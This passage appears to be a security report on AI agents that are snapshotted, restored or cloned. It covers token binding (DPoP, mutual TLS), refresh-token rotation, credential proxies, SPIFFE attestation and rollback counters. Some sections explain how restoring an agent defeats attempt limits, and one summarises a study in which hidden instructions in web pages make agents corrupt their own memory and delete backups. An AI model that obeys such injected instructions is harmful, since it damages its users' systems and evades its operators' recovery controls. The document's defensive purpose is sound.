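Security against reset attacks does not protect against someone who has the private key. In the CR1 game, the attacker gets answers from the prover but never its key. A clone of the invoice agent starts with the `.pem` file, so it can sign every new challenge. No stronger identification protocol would change this, as the argument about complete copies implies.

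### Attempt limits and other judgements

Restoring an agent can also undo decisions unrelated to its key. Suppose the invoice agent asks callers for a four-digit code before it discusses an account and locks the account after three wrong codes, keeping the count in its own memory. Without a restore, a caller who guesses has a 0.03% chance of getting in. A caller who can restore the agent after every third guess can try all 10,000 codes with at most 3,333 restores. The caller isn't attacking the key, so the agent may sign every login challenge correctly throughout.

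Goyal and Sahai show why better cryptography cannot fix this. They prove that a smartcard and a user who can reset it can jointly and securely compute any efficiently computable function of their private inputs. Their definition of security compares the protocol with an ideal world in which a trusted party receives both inputs and returns only the result. Even in that ideal world, the user can reset the card and run it again with a different input, as often as the user likes. A secure protocol ensures that the user learns nothing except the results of those runs, but it does not limit the number of runs.

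Whether this is acceptable depends on what each result reveals. Goyal and Sahai consider it suitable for a device that signs only messages that satisfy a rule, since running the device again yields only more permitted signatures. It is unsuitable for comparing two private numbers. Suppose a purchasing agent has a secret maximum price, in whole dollars up to $1,000,000, and tells a seller only whether an offer is within it. Each answer can halve the range of possible values, so 20 offers are enough to find the exact maximum. The agent could normally prevent this by ending the negotiation after three offers, but that limit fails if the seller can restore the agent to its starting state after each offer, because the agent then counts every offer as the first.

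Goyal and Sahai also describe a compromise for devices that should run only a limited number of times. If nobody resets the device, the usual guarantee of a single run holds. If somebody does, the user gains only what extra runs on inputs of their choice would reveal, but the protocol no longer enforces an attempt limit. *Refuting the Dream XOR Lemma via Ideal Obfuscation and Resettable MPC* (Badrinarayanan, Ishai and colleagues, 2022) extends resettable security to a new protocol for computations among several parties, although its purpose is to settle a question about hard-to-predict functions.

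The count of wrong codes, like a record of payments, belongs outside the recovery boundary, for example on the server that issued the four-digit code. Refusals that depend on how the agent interprets a request are harder to protect, because an outside service that stored them would also have to recognise a reworded request as the same one.

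## Binding tokens and sessions to one holder

Signing a fresh challenge proves that an agent holds its private key at the moment it logs in. Most services don't require signatures after that. The accounting system gives the invoice agent a session token and accepts requests from anyone who presents it, so a person who finds the token in a snapshot can use the agent's session without logging in.

The main remedies come from OAuth, a widely used framework for giving one program limited access to another. An authorisation server issues an access token, and a resource server, such as the payment service, accepts it. Access tokens are usually bearer tokens, but a server can bind them to a key.

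### A DPoP request, field by field

*OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) specifies a way to bind an access token to an agent's key using ordinary web requests. The agent generates a key pair and requests a token from the authorisation server, attaching a proof, which is a short signed record containing its public key. The server hashes that key and writes the hash, called a thumbprint, into the access token. If the token is a random string, the resource server can request the thumbprint from the authorisation server instead.

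The agent then sends a new proof with every request. Suppose it submits a payment to pay.example/payments at 10:02, using POST, the web method for sending data to a server. The proof has these main fields.

| Field | Content in the example | What the server checks |
|---|---|---|
| `jwk` | The agent's public key | The signature is valid under this key, and the key's thumbprint matches the one in the token |
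| `htm` | POST | The request uses this method |
| `htu` | pay.example/payments | The request went to this address |
| `iat` | 10:02 | The agent made the proof recently, within seconds or minutes |
| `jti` | A random identifier | No earlier proof used it, if the server keeps a record |
| `ath` | A hash of the access token | It matches the token in the request |
| `nonce` | A value the server sent earlier | It matches, if the server supplied one |

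Two more fields identify the signature algorithm and mark the record as a DPoP proof. Like the fixed label on a login challenge, the mark stops a server from accepting a signature that the agent made for another purpose.

The method and address in the proof prevent a dishonest service from using it elsewhere, and the token hash prevents anyone from moving it to a different token. But the proof does not cover the request body, which here contains the payee and the amount. Someone who captured the token and proof could attach them to a different payment order at the same address while the proof was still fresh, if the server did not check for repeated identifiers. The encrypted connection normally prevents this capture. Fett and colleagues left out the body to keep the scheme simple, but they allow developers to sign extra fields. A hash of the body would be a sensible addition for payments.

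The server's nonce guards against proofs made in advance. Without it, someone who controls the agent can sign proofs dated tomorrow and copy them to a machine that doesn't have the key. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who does this to get around the bank's audit controls. The server chooses the nonce unpredictably, so nobody can sign a proof containing tomorrow's nonce ahead of time. Despite its name, the nonce may appear in many proofs, and only `jti` has to be different in each one.

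After a restore, two clones whose random number generators start from the same state may produce the same `jti` values. A server that records these values will refuse the second clone's requests as replays. An immediate retry may also fail, because the other clone may have already used the next value in the sequence. An agent that repeats a payment request after a failure should keep the old idempotency key but sign a new proof.

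### Certificates and browser sessions

*OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens* (Campbell, Bradley and colleagues) binds the token to a certificate instead. In mutual TLS, both ends of an encrypted connection present certificates and prove that they hold the matching private keys. The access token contains a hash of the agent's certificate, which the resource server compares with the certificate on the connection. The agent therefore proves possession of its key once per connection and sends no separate proof that a thief could capture. However, many companies decrypt traffic at a shared gateway, which must then reliably pass the certificate to the resource server.

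Google's Device Bound Session Credentials apply a similar idea to browser cookies, which matters for agents that operate websites through a browser. At login, the browser creates a key pair and registers the public key with the site. The site issues a cookie that lasts only minutes, and the browser must sign with the private key to renew it. Most of the site still checks an ordinary cookie, so it needs few changes, but a stolen cookie works until it expires.

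All three methods protect against a thief who has only the token or cookie, for instance from a log file. DPoP and certificate binding stop the thief immediately if the resource server enforces the binding. Fett and colleagues warn that a server that doesn't support DPoP will probably accept a DPoP token as an ordinary bearer token.

None of these methods stops someone who copied the private key in the same snapshot as the token. For example, a clone started from a full E2B snapshot can sign a proof with the right address, the current time and a new identifier. If the server requires a nonce, the clone can request one. With certificate binding, the clone can open its own connection and present the same certificate.

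Binding still helps when the token and the key are on different sides of the recovery boundary. If a developer's code copies an access token into LangGraph's state but leaves the key in a file, a stolen checkpoint contains a token that the thief can't use. A Hermes snapshot may contain only the key. The key is also useless on its own, unless the agent logs in with it, in which case the thief can use it to request a new token. Hardware that never releases the key prevents it from being copied, but a program running inside the agent can still use the hardware to sign.

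### Keeping a record of spent tokens

To make the manager's approval for invoice 118 single-use, the server has to keep a record of spent tokens. Key binding is not enough, because the restored agent holds the same key as the agent that spent the approval. A record like this stopped reuse in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues.

The record can be small because the server needs to store only each token's unique identifier, or a hash of it, and a deletion time no earlier than the token's expiry. A server that accepts DPoP proofs for five minutes and receives 1,000 requests a second has to remember 300,000 identifiers, which take up less than 10 MB at 32 bytes each. The server has to keep an entry for 30 days if an approval is valid that long, and permanently if the approval never expires.

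The server must also check and update the record in a single step. If two clones send the same approval at once, and the server checks both requests before recording either, both will succeed. A database can prevent this by rejecting duplicate identifiers. The server then acts on a request only if storing its identifier succeeds.

Large services run several replicas of a server. If five replicas keep separate records of used approvals, the same approval can work five times, once at each. Fett and colleagues acknowledge that strict single use may not be feasible when the servers behind one address share no state.

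Sharing the record adds delay, especially between distant data centres. If the link between them fails, a replica has to reject valid tokens or risk accepting one twice. A company can avoid most of this coordination by using each token's identifier to assign it to one replica and having the other replicas forward requests there. Tokens assigned to a failed replica are then unusable until it recovers. Delaying a payment is usually better than making it twice, but for requests that only read data, a short expiry time may be enough without a shared record.

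Single-use tokens can also reveal that an agent has been copied. The secrets manager HashiCorp Vault can deliver a secret through a wrapping token, which can retrieve it only once. A forum discussion, *Response wrapping and horizontal scaling*, describes a platform that starts several copies of an application with the same wrapping token, so only one copy can retrieve the secret. If the other copies belong to a thief, each failed attempt is a useful warning. But if an operator deliberately starts ten clones with the same token, nine cannot get the secret. The platform would have to request a separate token for each clone.

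### The token that came back in Vault

A record of spent tokens can itself be restored to an earlier version. Vault keeps its tokens in a database, which administrators back up with snapshots. The bug report mentioned earlier, GitHub issue 28378 from 2024, concerned a single-use token for creating such a snapshot. When the database was restored, the token reappeared and nobody could revoke it.

The token probably came back because the snapshot still contained it. Creating the snapshot was the token's one permitted use, so Vault copied the database during that use and could finish deleting the token from the live database only afterwards.

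Limiting how many times a backup job's token can be used reduces the harm if it leaks. In *How to make a policy for creating raft storage snapshots?*, one user had to allow two uses to take a snapshot, apparently because logging in counted as the first.

Zheng and colleagues reasonably treat the bug report as evidence that spent credentials come back in production software, though it describes a token that returned to a database, not an attacker who used one twice. The broader risk doesn't depend on this bug because, according to HashiCorp, restoring a snapshot overwrites the cluster's state with the snapshot's data. Any token that was unspent in the snapshot can become unspent again, even if someone used or revoked it after the snapshot.

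Tokens issued after the snapshot, by contrast, stop working after a restore, because the restored database has no entry for them. In *Performing restore from snapshot invalidates existing auto-unseal recovery keys*, a user reports that an administrator's token that had worked before the restore was refused afterwards with the error "permission denied".

Suppose the company restores both the invoice agent and its approval server to their 10:01 state after a storage failure. The agent's workflow record and the server's list will then both show the approval for invoice 118 as unused, and only the bank will still have a record of the payment.

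An expiry time written into the token limits the damage, because a restored server will still refuse an expired token once its clock is correct. The administrator can also change the key that signs tokens, so the server rejects every token issued before the restore. Every agent then has to log in again, and managers have to repeat any approvals that had not been used.

### Refresh tokens after a restore

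Access tokens often expire within an hour. The authorisation server can also issue a refresh token, which the agent exchanges for a new access token instead of logging in again. Refresh tokens may last for days or months, which makes them more valuable to a thief.

*Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) requires servers to either bind or rotate the refresh tokens of public clients, which are programs with no secret of their own to identify them to the server. Binding ties the refresh token to a key. With rotation, every exchange returns a new refresh token and cancels the old one. The server tracks which refresh tokens descend from the same login. If anyone presents a cancelled token, the server revokes the current token from that login.

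A restore can trigger this alarm without any thief:

1. At 10:00, the platform saves a checkpoint that contains refresh token R1.
2. At 10:05, the agent exchanges R1 for R2 and a new access token. The server marks R1 as used.
3. At 10:20, an operator restores the agent from the 10:00 checkpoint. R2 disappears from the agent's state and R1 comes back.
4. The agent presents R1. The server finds that it has already been used and revokes R2.
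5. The agent has no working refresh token, so somebody has to authorise it again.

The server received R1 twice, 15 minutes apart. It would have received the same two requests if a thief had read R1 from the checkpoint. Lodderstedt and colleagues accept that the server can't determine which party is legitimate. If the server revokes the current token, the thief can't get new tokens, but the honest client has to log in again.

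A false alarm occurs whenever the agent refreshed its token between the checkpoint and the restore. If it refreshes every L minutes and the restore goes back d minutes, the probability of a false alarm is about

min(1, d/L),

assuming that the timing of checkpoints is unrelated to the timing of refreshes. For a restore that goes back 20 minutes, this is one in three with hourly refreshes and a certainty with refreshes every five minutes. Shorter access tokens therefore make rotation harder to combine with checkpoints.

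Some servers accept a used refresh token again for a few seconds, in case the network lost the response that contained the new one. That does not help an agent restored 15 minutes later. A much longer grace period would help, but a thief could also reuse a stolen token during that time.

### Which copy is locked out

Suppose a thief starts a clone from the 10:00 checkpoint while the original agent keeps running. The resource servers don't check with the authorisation server for revocations, so they accept each new access token until it expires an hour after issue. The outcome depends on who presents R1 and when.

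| Use of R1 | First agent refused | When the server detects reuse | Access that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original at 10:05, clone at 10:20 | Clone, at 10:20 | 10:20 | Original's access token, until 11:05 |
| Clone at 10:03, original at 10:05 | Original, at 10:05 | 10:05 | Clone's access token, until 11:03 |
| Clone at 10:03, original never | Neither | Never | Clone can keep renewing until the server ends the session |

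If the clone presents R1 first, the honest agent gets an error. An operator who assumes the refused agent is the intruder will investigate the wrong one. If the operator instead just logs the honest agent in again, they may never learn that the clone existed, and it can keep working until 11:03.

More generally, if the two agents present R1 at times a and b, the server detects the copy at max(a, b). The agent that presented R1 first may have renewed its access several times by then. Its last access token expires no later than max(a, b) + L, where L is now the lifetime of an access token. Resource servers could reject that token sooner by checking each token with the authorisation server, but this adds a request to every call.

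In the case in the table's last row, the thief doesn't have to race the agent. Operators often stop an agent when it finishes a task but keep its snapshots. If the agent never presents R1 again, a thief who does will look like the only client. Revoking the session when the agent stops would prevent this. Lodderstedt and colleagues also recommend that refresh tokens expire after a period of inactivity, which stops a thief from using tokens in old snapshots but not in recent ones.

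Rotation without reuse detection is even weaker. *If your refresh token gets stolen, rotation alone won't save you* explains that the agent that uses the token first keeps the session, while the other gets an error and the server raises no alarm.

If the server does not rotate a key-bound refresh token, the agent restored at 10:20 can present the same token as before, sign a proof and carry on. A clone with the key can do the same, and the server will not detect it. Companies therefore have to choose between rotation, which can detect copies but interrupts legitimate restores, and key binding without rotation, which does neither.

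Combining rotation with key binding prevents one kind of sabotage, though it does not remove this choice. With rotation alone, someone who finds a used refresh token in a snapshot can log the agent out by presenting it. Key binding stops anyone without the key from doing this, provided the server checks the key proof before it checks whether the token was used.

### Starting a new session after a restore

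A platform can avoid false alarms by giving the agent a new session after every restore. Before the agent sends its first request, the platform revokes the old session, deletes the old tokens from the restored state and has the agent log in again. Revocation is necessary because other snapshots may contain copies of the old tokens. If the operator deliberately starts clones, the platform can give each one its own session, so that services can log which session each request came from.

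The security of the new session depends on how the agent logs in. If it uses a private key from the snapshot, a thief's clone can log in too. If it uses a credential that the platform keeps outside the snapshot, a thief who runs the clone elsewhere cannot log in. If a person has to log in for the agent, a restore at night may leave it idle until morning.

The platform also has to detect restores. A generation identifier reveals only restores of a whole virtual machine, so software that restores files or a conversation should start the new session itself.

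Short token lifetimes make old snapshots less useful to an attacker. If the platform takes a snapshot at a random moment, a one-hour token in it has 30 minutes left on average, and a five-minute token has two and a half minutes. But 1,000 agents with five-minute tokens make 12,000 token exchanges an hour, and if the authorisation server fails, all of them lose access within five minutes. Short-lived access tokens also don't help if the snapshot contains a refresh token or login key that still works.

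In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a report for the OpenID Foundation, South (2025) notes that long tasks may outlast an agent's first access token. Such tasks need a way to renew access, and South recommends that operators also be able to revoke an agent's credentials promptly.

An operator can also require fresh authorisation, so that a person reviews the agent's pending actions before it resumes. This can catch changes that no token check would detect, such as a recipient leaving the company after the checkpoint. But reviews take time, and South warns that users who face thousands of requests may approve them reflexively. A manager who approved invoice 118 at 10:00 may mistake a second prompt at 10:35 for a glitch and approve it again. The prompt should show that the agent has been restored and list any payment already recorded for that invoice. Asking only before irreversible actions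 would limit the number of prompts.

### Requirements in MCP and workload identity drafts

The tool protocol MCP originally had no authentication. By October 2025, according to South, its community had adopted OAuth 2.1 and made PKCE mandatory. With PKCE, the agent sends a hash of a secret at the start of a login and reveals the secret at the end, so someone who intercepts the login code cannot use it. PKCE does not protect the token that the agent receives from the login.

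MCP's November 2025 specification makes authorisation optional and does not require key-bound tokens. When an agent uses authorisation to reach a tool over the web, it sends an ordinary bearer token with every request. The tool's server must check that the token was meant for that server, so a dishonest server can't use a token it receives to access another one. The specification also requires authorisation servers to rotate refresh tokens for public clients, so a restored MCP agent can set off the false alarm described above.

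For tools that run as local programs, the specification recommends taking credentials from the environment settings, which a full memory snapshot would include. The tool's server may also have its own credentials, which a snapshot of the server could expose even if the agent never held them. South reports that MCP had not fully standardised how such a server logs in to the services behind it, such as GitHub, and that developers often wrote their own solutions.

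Workload identity standards come closer to key binding. The WIMSE working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) is drafting ways for workloads, which are running programs or containers, to identify themselves to one another. Its drafts put a workload's public key in its credential and have the workload prove that it holds the private key, through mutual TLS or a signed proof much like DPoP's. A related system, SPIFFE, issues short-lived credentials after checking properties of the program that requests them. A clone started by the company's own platform may well have the same properties as the original and receive a valid credential.

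In their April 2026 survey, Otsuka and colleagues rated WIMSE and SPIFFE as ready for production, but only for establishing identity, since neither determines what a workload may do. They rated MCP as a partial solution. AIMS, an individual proposal to the WIMSE group, combines existing standards and covers an agent's whole lifecycle, but they also rated it as a partial solution because its security sections were unfinished.

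## Keeping keys outside the snapshot

A thief who finds a key-bound token and its private key in the same snapshot can use both. Developers can prevent this by storing the key somewhere the agent's checkpoints don't include. A proxy can add the key to the agent's outgoing requests, a separate service can sign for the agent, or the platform can issue a short-lived credential after checking what software is running. The table compares these arrangements with storing the key in the agent's own files, assuming the snapshot saves both files and memory.

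| Arrangement | What the snapshot contains | Stolen copy running elsewhere | Clone on the company's platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key in files or memory | The key | Can use the key until the company revokes it | Can use the key |
| Credential proxy | A placeholder, and sometimes a token for the proxy | Cannot use the key unless it can reach the proxy | Can use the key if the proxy accepts its requests |
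| Signing service or hardware module | Signatures already made, and sometimes a token for the service | Can send those signatures, but needs the service for new ones | Can get new signatures if the service accepts its requests |
| Credential issued after attestation | The current credential and its private key | Can use the credential until it expires | Can get a new credential of its own |

If the API key is in `.env`, the invoice agent makes its 10:02 request to pay invoice 118 by reading the file, copying the key into a request header and sending the request to pay.example. The payment service finds the key in its records and makes the payment. But any other program in the sandbox can read the file too. Vercel warns in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* that malicious code can copy such a key to another server, where it stays usable long after the sandbox has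 stopped.

### Proxies that add the credential

With a credential proxy, the API key never enters the sandbox:

1. The developer stores the key with the platform under a name and writes a network rule that links the name to pay.example.
2. The agent sends its payment request with a placeholder, or nothing, where the key would go.
3. The request passes through the proxy, which runs outside the sandbox. The proxy decrypts it and finds the rule for pay.example.
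4. The proxy looks up the key, writes it into the header and sends the request to the payment service over a new encrypted connection.
5. The proxy passes the response back to the agent.

To decrypt the request, the proxy has to pose as pay.example, so the sandbox must accept a certificate that the real site did not issue. Vercel's firewall creates a separate certificate authority for each sandbox and adds it to the sandbox's list of trusted authorities.

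Several makers of agent sandboxes now offer such proxies. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a proxy on the user's computer that overwrites the header, and the agent sees only a placeholder such as `proxy-managed`. Deno substitutes secrets only in requests to hosts the developer has approved. Cloudflare (2026) has the developer write a short function for each host, and the function runs outside the sandbox and adds the key. E2B's version is in private beta, according to its *Overview*.

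A proxy also prevents a restore from bringing back an old key. E2B's sandbox network configuration contains only a reference to the secret, and the proxy looks up the current value for each request. If the company replaces the API key at 10:20, the agent restored at 10:30 will use the new one.

These are the vendors' own descriptions, and they cover only credentials that the developer hands to the proxy. E2B warns that any code in the sandbox can still read a key that a developer passes in as an environment variable or builds into a template. E2B's proxy adds secrets only to encrypted requests.

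The response can also bring a secret into the sandbox. If the invoice agent logs in to the accounting system through the proxy, the system returns a session token, which ends up in the agent's memory and in the next snapshot. To avoid this, the proxy would have to log in itself and keep the token. An approved host could even return the API key, for instance on a debugging page that displays request headers.

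A proxy that only fills in headers cannot sign a payment order. It also complicates key-bound tokens. With mutual TLS, the proxy needs the private key because it connects to the payment service.

### Signing services and hardware keys

A signing service holds the private key and signs on request. To pay invoice 118, the agent sends the payment order to the service. The service checks who is asking and whether the order meets the company's rules, then signs it and returns the signature. The agent then sends the signed order to the bank. The key may be on an ordinary server or in a hardware security module, a device that signs with its keys but doesn't release them.

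Restoring the agent cannot make such a service repeat a nonce, because the service has its own random number generator. The service can also record what it has signed and reject a second order for invoice 118. Both benefits disappear if somebody restores the signing server itself.

The signing service has to see the whole payment order to apply any rules. Many signing interfaces accept a hash of the message instead, which saves time but hides the payee and the amount. An agent that can get any hash signed has nearly the same power as one that holds the key. The main difference is that the company can cut off the agent's access to the signing service.

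A snapshot can still contain signatures when the key is kept elsewhere. If the platform takes a checkpoint after the signing service has signed a payment order but before the agent sends it, every clone starts with a valid signed order, and only the bank can then prevent a double payment.

Some keys that appear to be stored in hardware are actually stored in a file. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a chip that stores keys and signs with them. Virtual machines often have a simulated TPM instead, and the hypervisor keeps its secrets on disk. If a snapshot includes those secrets, a clone gets a working copy of the key. An enclave, a protected area of a processor's memory, can also hold a key, but someone may be able to roll back the enclave's saved data.

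### Attestation with SPIFFE and SPIRE

Attestation is signed evidence from hardware or a platform about what software is running. A platform can use it to give an agent a credential without first giving it a password. South suggests SPIFFE, the workload identity system mentioned earlier, as a model for agents. Software called SPIRE issues its credentials. For the invoice agent, the process works as follows:

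1. An administrator registers the agent. The entry might say that a program with a certain hash, running under a certain user account on a certain host, may use the name spiffe://company.example/invoice-agent.
2. A SPIRE helper program on the host proves the host's identity to the SPIRE server, for example with a document that the cloud provider has signed.
3. The agent asks the helper for a credential and presents no secret. The helper asks the operating system which process is calling and looks up its user account and program hash.
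4. If these match the entry, the agent receives a certificate with its name and the matching private key. By default, the certificate is valid for an hour.
5. The agent opens a mutual TLS connection to the payment service with this certificate and sends the payment.

A thief who runs a stolen snapshot on a laptop can use the certificate until its one-hour lifetime ends but can't renew it, because the laptop is not a registered host. This assumes the helper runs outside the snapshot. If it runs inside the same virtual machine, the snapshot may contain the helper's own key as well.

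A clone on the company's platform can renew its certificate indefinitely. If it runs from the same image, under the same account and on the same host, it matches the registered entry whenever the original does. The two certificates have different keys but the same name, invoice-agent, so a payment service that checks only the name will treat them alike.

Attestation also provides no information about an agent's history. The agent restored at 10:30 has the same program hash as the one that paid at 10:02, although the restored agent's workflow record no longer shows the payment. The hash also stays the same after an agent reads malicious instructions on a web page.

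Stronger hardware does not change this. A TPM can sign a record of the software the machine loaded at startup, together with a fresh challenge from the verifier. The challenge proves that the signature is new, but not that the agent's memory is up to date or that no other copy of the agent exists.

South points out that SPIFFE and SPIRE depend on control of the infrastructure, so a supplier who cannot see a company's hosts has no basis for trusting that company's measurements.

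### What a clone must lack

With all these arrangements, a clone that can reach the proxy, the signing service or the issuer can still use the company's authority without having a long-term key. A guide from Varlock, which makes a credential proxy, describes a token shared by every agent that lets them send requests through the proxy but not read its secrets. If the token is in the sandbox, a full snapshot contains it. Anyone who has the token and can reach the proxy could then pay an invoice with a key they have never seen. By default, Varlock's proxy also lets agents contact hosts that no rule covers, so malicious code could send the token to an outsider. A strict setting blocks requests to those hosts.

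Like any verifier, the proxy can reject a clone only by relying on something that the platform did not copy. For example, the platform can give each sandbox its own network link and have the proxy identify the sandbox by that link, so the sandbox needs no token. A clone gets a new link, and the proxy adds no key until the platform attaches a rule to that link. Vercel's separate certificate authorities let the firewall decrypt a sandbox's traffic, but they don't show whether the sandbox is a clone.

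E2B can start up to 100 forks from one saved state. If forks inherit the original's network rules by default, all 100 can pay with the company's key. An operator can check whether they do by giving a test sandbox a dummy key, forking it and having each fork contact a server that records the headers.

Another option is to register each instance separately. AWS gives every Lambda MicroVM a unique ID when it starts from an image. A controller outside the machine could send the new machine a one-time code, which the machine would use to register a newly generated public key with the signing service. A clone of the original image would have no registered key. But a snapshot taken after registration would contain the new private key, so the controller would have to cancel the old registration at every restore or clone.

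A host binding makes access depend on a chip in one physical computer. It blocks a copy running on another computer, but two clones on the same computer may both be able to use the chip. The platform also cannot move a legitimate agent to another computer without registering it again.

The operator still has to decide which copies should have access. Ten forks that search documents may all need access, but only one fork should be able to pay suppliers. According to Vercel's *Sandbox firewall*, a sandbox can start with internet access, collect its data and lose that access before untrusted code runs. A platform could similarly start every restored agent without credentials and add them once the operator has checked what the agent is about to do.

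South also describes a gateway that checks an agent's own identity token and exchanges it for the API key that an older service expects. The gateway can then log which agent used a shared key, but it still could not distinguish between two clones that presented the same identity token.

### Removing secrets before a snapshot

An agent has to keep some secrets in memory while it works, such as the keys of an open encrypted connection. A generation identifier changes only when a machine restarts from the snapshot, and by then the clone already has those keys. AWS concluded in a 2024 talk that connection keys should not be in the snapshot.

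Catangiu (2020), an engineer at Amazon, proposed MADV_WIPEONSUSPEND, a Linux feature for keeping secrets out of snapshots. A program would mark the parts of its memory that held secrets, and the kernel would fill them with zeros whenever the machine suspended. When the machine resumed, the zeros would indicate that the program needed new keys.

The feature did not cover files, so the agent's `.env` and `.pem` files would have stayed in the snapshot. The kernel would wipe marked memory only if the hypervisor made the machine suspend itself. If the hypervisor instead paused the machine and copied its memory, the secrets would be in the copy. The trial code could also leave some marked memory uncleared after an error.

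Another kernel developer, Michal Hocko, asked how a program would learn that the kernel had wiped its memory (quoted in Wysocki, 2020). The program could check for zeros before each use of a key, but the machine might suspend between the check and the use.

Linux does not appear to have adopted the feature. Later work tried to coordinate the whole machine instead. Linux Plumbers Conference's *#snapsafe* (2022) reports experiments with systemd, the program that manages services on most Linux systems. By 2024 AWS had a prototype in which systemd would bring services to a safe stopping point before a snapshot, for example after they had closed their encrypted connections. After a restore, systemd would notify every component before resuming normal operation.

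Developers can already get much of the same protection from hooks, which are functions in an application that the platform calls at fixed points. AWS's *Best practices for Lambda MicroVMs* recommends cleaning up in one hook before a suspension and reopening connections in another afterwards. The invoice agent could use them like this:

1. The agent becomes idle, and Lambda calls its `/suspend` hook. The agent closes its connections, revokes its session token, deletes its key files and overwrites the keys in memory.
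2. Lambda saves the machine's memory and disk.
3. A new request arrives. Lambda restarts the machine and calls the `/resume` hook, which fetches new credentials from a secrets manager.
4. The agent refuses to make payments until the hook has finished.

The hook runs under an execution role, a set of permissions that the customer assigns to running machines (AWS, *Security and permissions*), so it can fetch the credentials without a password from the snapshot. AWS's *MicrovmHooks* limits the `/resume` hook to 60 seconds, so a slow secrets manager could leave the agent without credentials.

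To keep secrets out of a shared image, developers can have Lambda wait for the application's `/ready` hook before it takes the snapshot, so the application can delete secrets it needed during the build. AWS offers similar hooks for Java functions, which run before a snapshot and after a restore. Permissions are a stronger safeguard. AWS uses one role to build an image and another to run it. If the build role has no access to production keys, the build process cannot fetch them and store them in the image.

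Hooks work only if the program finds every copy of a secret. A key may remain in a log, in the disk space of a deleted file or in the agent's conversation. Many programming languages also make extra copies of text in memory that a program can't reliably overwrite. If an attacker controls the agent, the cleanup may not happen. Hooks are therefore best kept for secrets that must be in the sandbox. A proxy or signing service can hold the rest.

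### Protecting the snapshot store

Firecracker saves a running virtual machine to external storage, along with any secrets the cleanup missed. The company should protect that storage as carefully as it protects its passwords.

Encrypting snapshots helps if someone steals a disk or gains access to the stored files. AWS's *Security model for Lambda SnapStart* covers a service that starts functions from snapshots, which AWS encrypts by default. Customers can use a key they manage themselves. But encryption does not stop someone with permission to restore a snapshot, because the platform decrypts it for them. If they can also open a command line in the restored machine, they may be able to read its files. For MicroVMs, AWS makes command-line access a separate permission. Its example policy for operators lets them run, suspend and resume machines but omits that permission.

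Old snapshots should also expire. SnapStart deletes snapshots that haven't been used for 14 days, according to AWS's documentation for its China regions, whereas E2B keeps them indefinitely by default. Deleting one snapshot may not remove a secret completely, since it can also be in backups and in later snapshots of clones. If all these copies are encrypted with the same key, destroying that key makes them all unreadable, including any that the company wanted to keep.

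Revoking a credential is more dependable than searching for every copy. An API key that the payment service no longer accepts can't authorise a payment, however many old snapshots contain it. Revocation does not work for a key that decrypts stored files, because a thief who has the key and the files can decrypt them without going through any service.

The store also needs protection from the agent itself. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (Chen, Denis and colleagues, 2026) examines agents that run on a user's own computer. An attacker can use instructions hidden in a document or web page to make such an agent corrupt its own memory, instructions or settings. The operating system can't easily block this, because the agent normally has permission to edit those files.

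The researchers tested whether backups could undo the damage. They kept some backups under the agent's own user account and others under a protected account that the agent could not write to. Both kinds restored the agent's files after an ordinary attack. When the attack also tried to destroy the backups, only the protected ones survived. In a further test with eight attacks, protected backups restored the files exactly. These are small tests, but the main result follows from file permissions, because an attacker who controls the agent can delete whatever the agent can delete.

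For credentials, the agent must also be unable to read the snapshot store. Otherwise, an attacker could make the agent search its old snapshots for keys that a later cleanup removed.

An operator with a protected store still has to work out which backup is clean. A recent backup may contain the attacker's changes, and restoring an older one loses legitimate work. In the study's attack-free runs, the median session changed one item of the agent's saved state, and the average ranged from 0.15 to 2.09 items depending on the type of work. Automatic detectors were of limited help. One flagged all 55 attacks but also 58 of 60 normal runs. Another flagged only 3 of the 60 normal runs, but it could assess only 23 of the attacks and caught 15 of those.

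A stolen key remains unsafe after the operator restores a clean backup. If the attacker copied the invoice agent's signing key, a backup from the day before the attack will contain the same key. The operator has to revoke that key and give the agent a new one before the agent resumes work.

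## Detecting rollbacks and duplicate copies with state that cannot be rewound

After the 10:30 restore, nothing in the invoice agent's own state shows that it is half an hour out of date. Detecting the rollback requires a value that the restore cannot change, such as a monotonic counter, which can only go up.

Researchers developed this idea for trusted execution environments (TEEs), which use hardware to isolate a single program (an enclave) or a whole operating system (a confidential virtual machine) from the rest of the machine. Files on disk are outside this protection, so whoever controls the machine can give the isolated software an old but genuine file. State continuity is the requirement that a program resume after an interruption in the state it was in before. According to *Chimera* (2026), TEEs still don't guarantee this.

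### Numbering each saved state

Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues (2025), in *It's a Feature, Not a Bug*, describe the usual procedure. To save a state, the software hashes each file and then hashes the list of results, which gives one digest D for everything. It combines D with the counter's new value n and signs the result:

seal = Sign(H(D, n)).

When the software later loads a state, it checks that the signature is valid, n equals the counter's current value, and the files match D.

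Suppose the invoice agent's 10:01 state is saved with the number 7, and recording the payment at 10:02 raises the counter to 8. If someone loads the 10:01 files at 10:30, the saved 7 doesn't match the counter's 8, so the software won't run. Changing the saved 7 to an 8 would invalidate the signature. This check works only if the attacker cannot alter the software that performs it, which is why the research assumes a TEE.

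The same check can cover the program itself. *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026) describes Keyfort, a system for small devices that also prevents an outdated program from being reinstalled. Otherwise, an attacker could reinstall a version with a known flaw and use it to read data that version had encrypted.

### A crash between the two writes

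Saving a state takes two writes, one to the counter and one to the disk, and the machine may crash between them. If the software advances the counter to 8 first and the machine then crashes, the newest file on disk is still numbered 7. The honest agent can then never start again, because no file matches the counter.

Writing the file first allows a rollback. A crash can leave state 8 on disk while the counter still reads 7, so the software must accept either state to avoid a lockout. If the agent checks four-digit codes, an attacker can submit a guess, see that it is wrong, and cut the power before the counter advances. The attacker can then load state 7 and guess again, without the agent ever recording a failed attempt. A similar gap exists between making a payment and saving a checkpoint, and reversing their order doesn't close it either.

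*Memoir* (Parno, Lorch and colleagues, 2011) considers a two-phase method in which the program returns its answer encrypted and decrypts it only after the new state is safely stored. An attacker could still measure the answer's size or how long it took, guess from that whether the code they had tried was wrong, and abandon the attempt before it was recorded.

### How Memoir recovers

Memoir stores a summary of every request so far instead of a count. After request rₙ, the summary is

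Hₙ = Hash(Hₙ₋₁, rₙ).

A security chip holds the latest summary in a small amount of protected memory. Suppose the agent is in state 7 and receives request r₈, which is a guess at the code.

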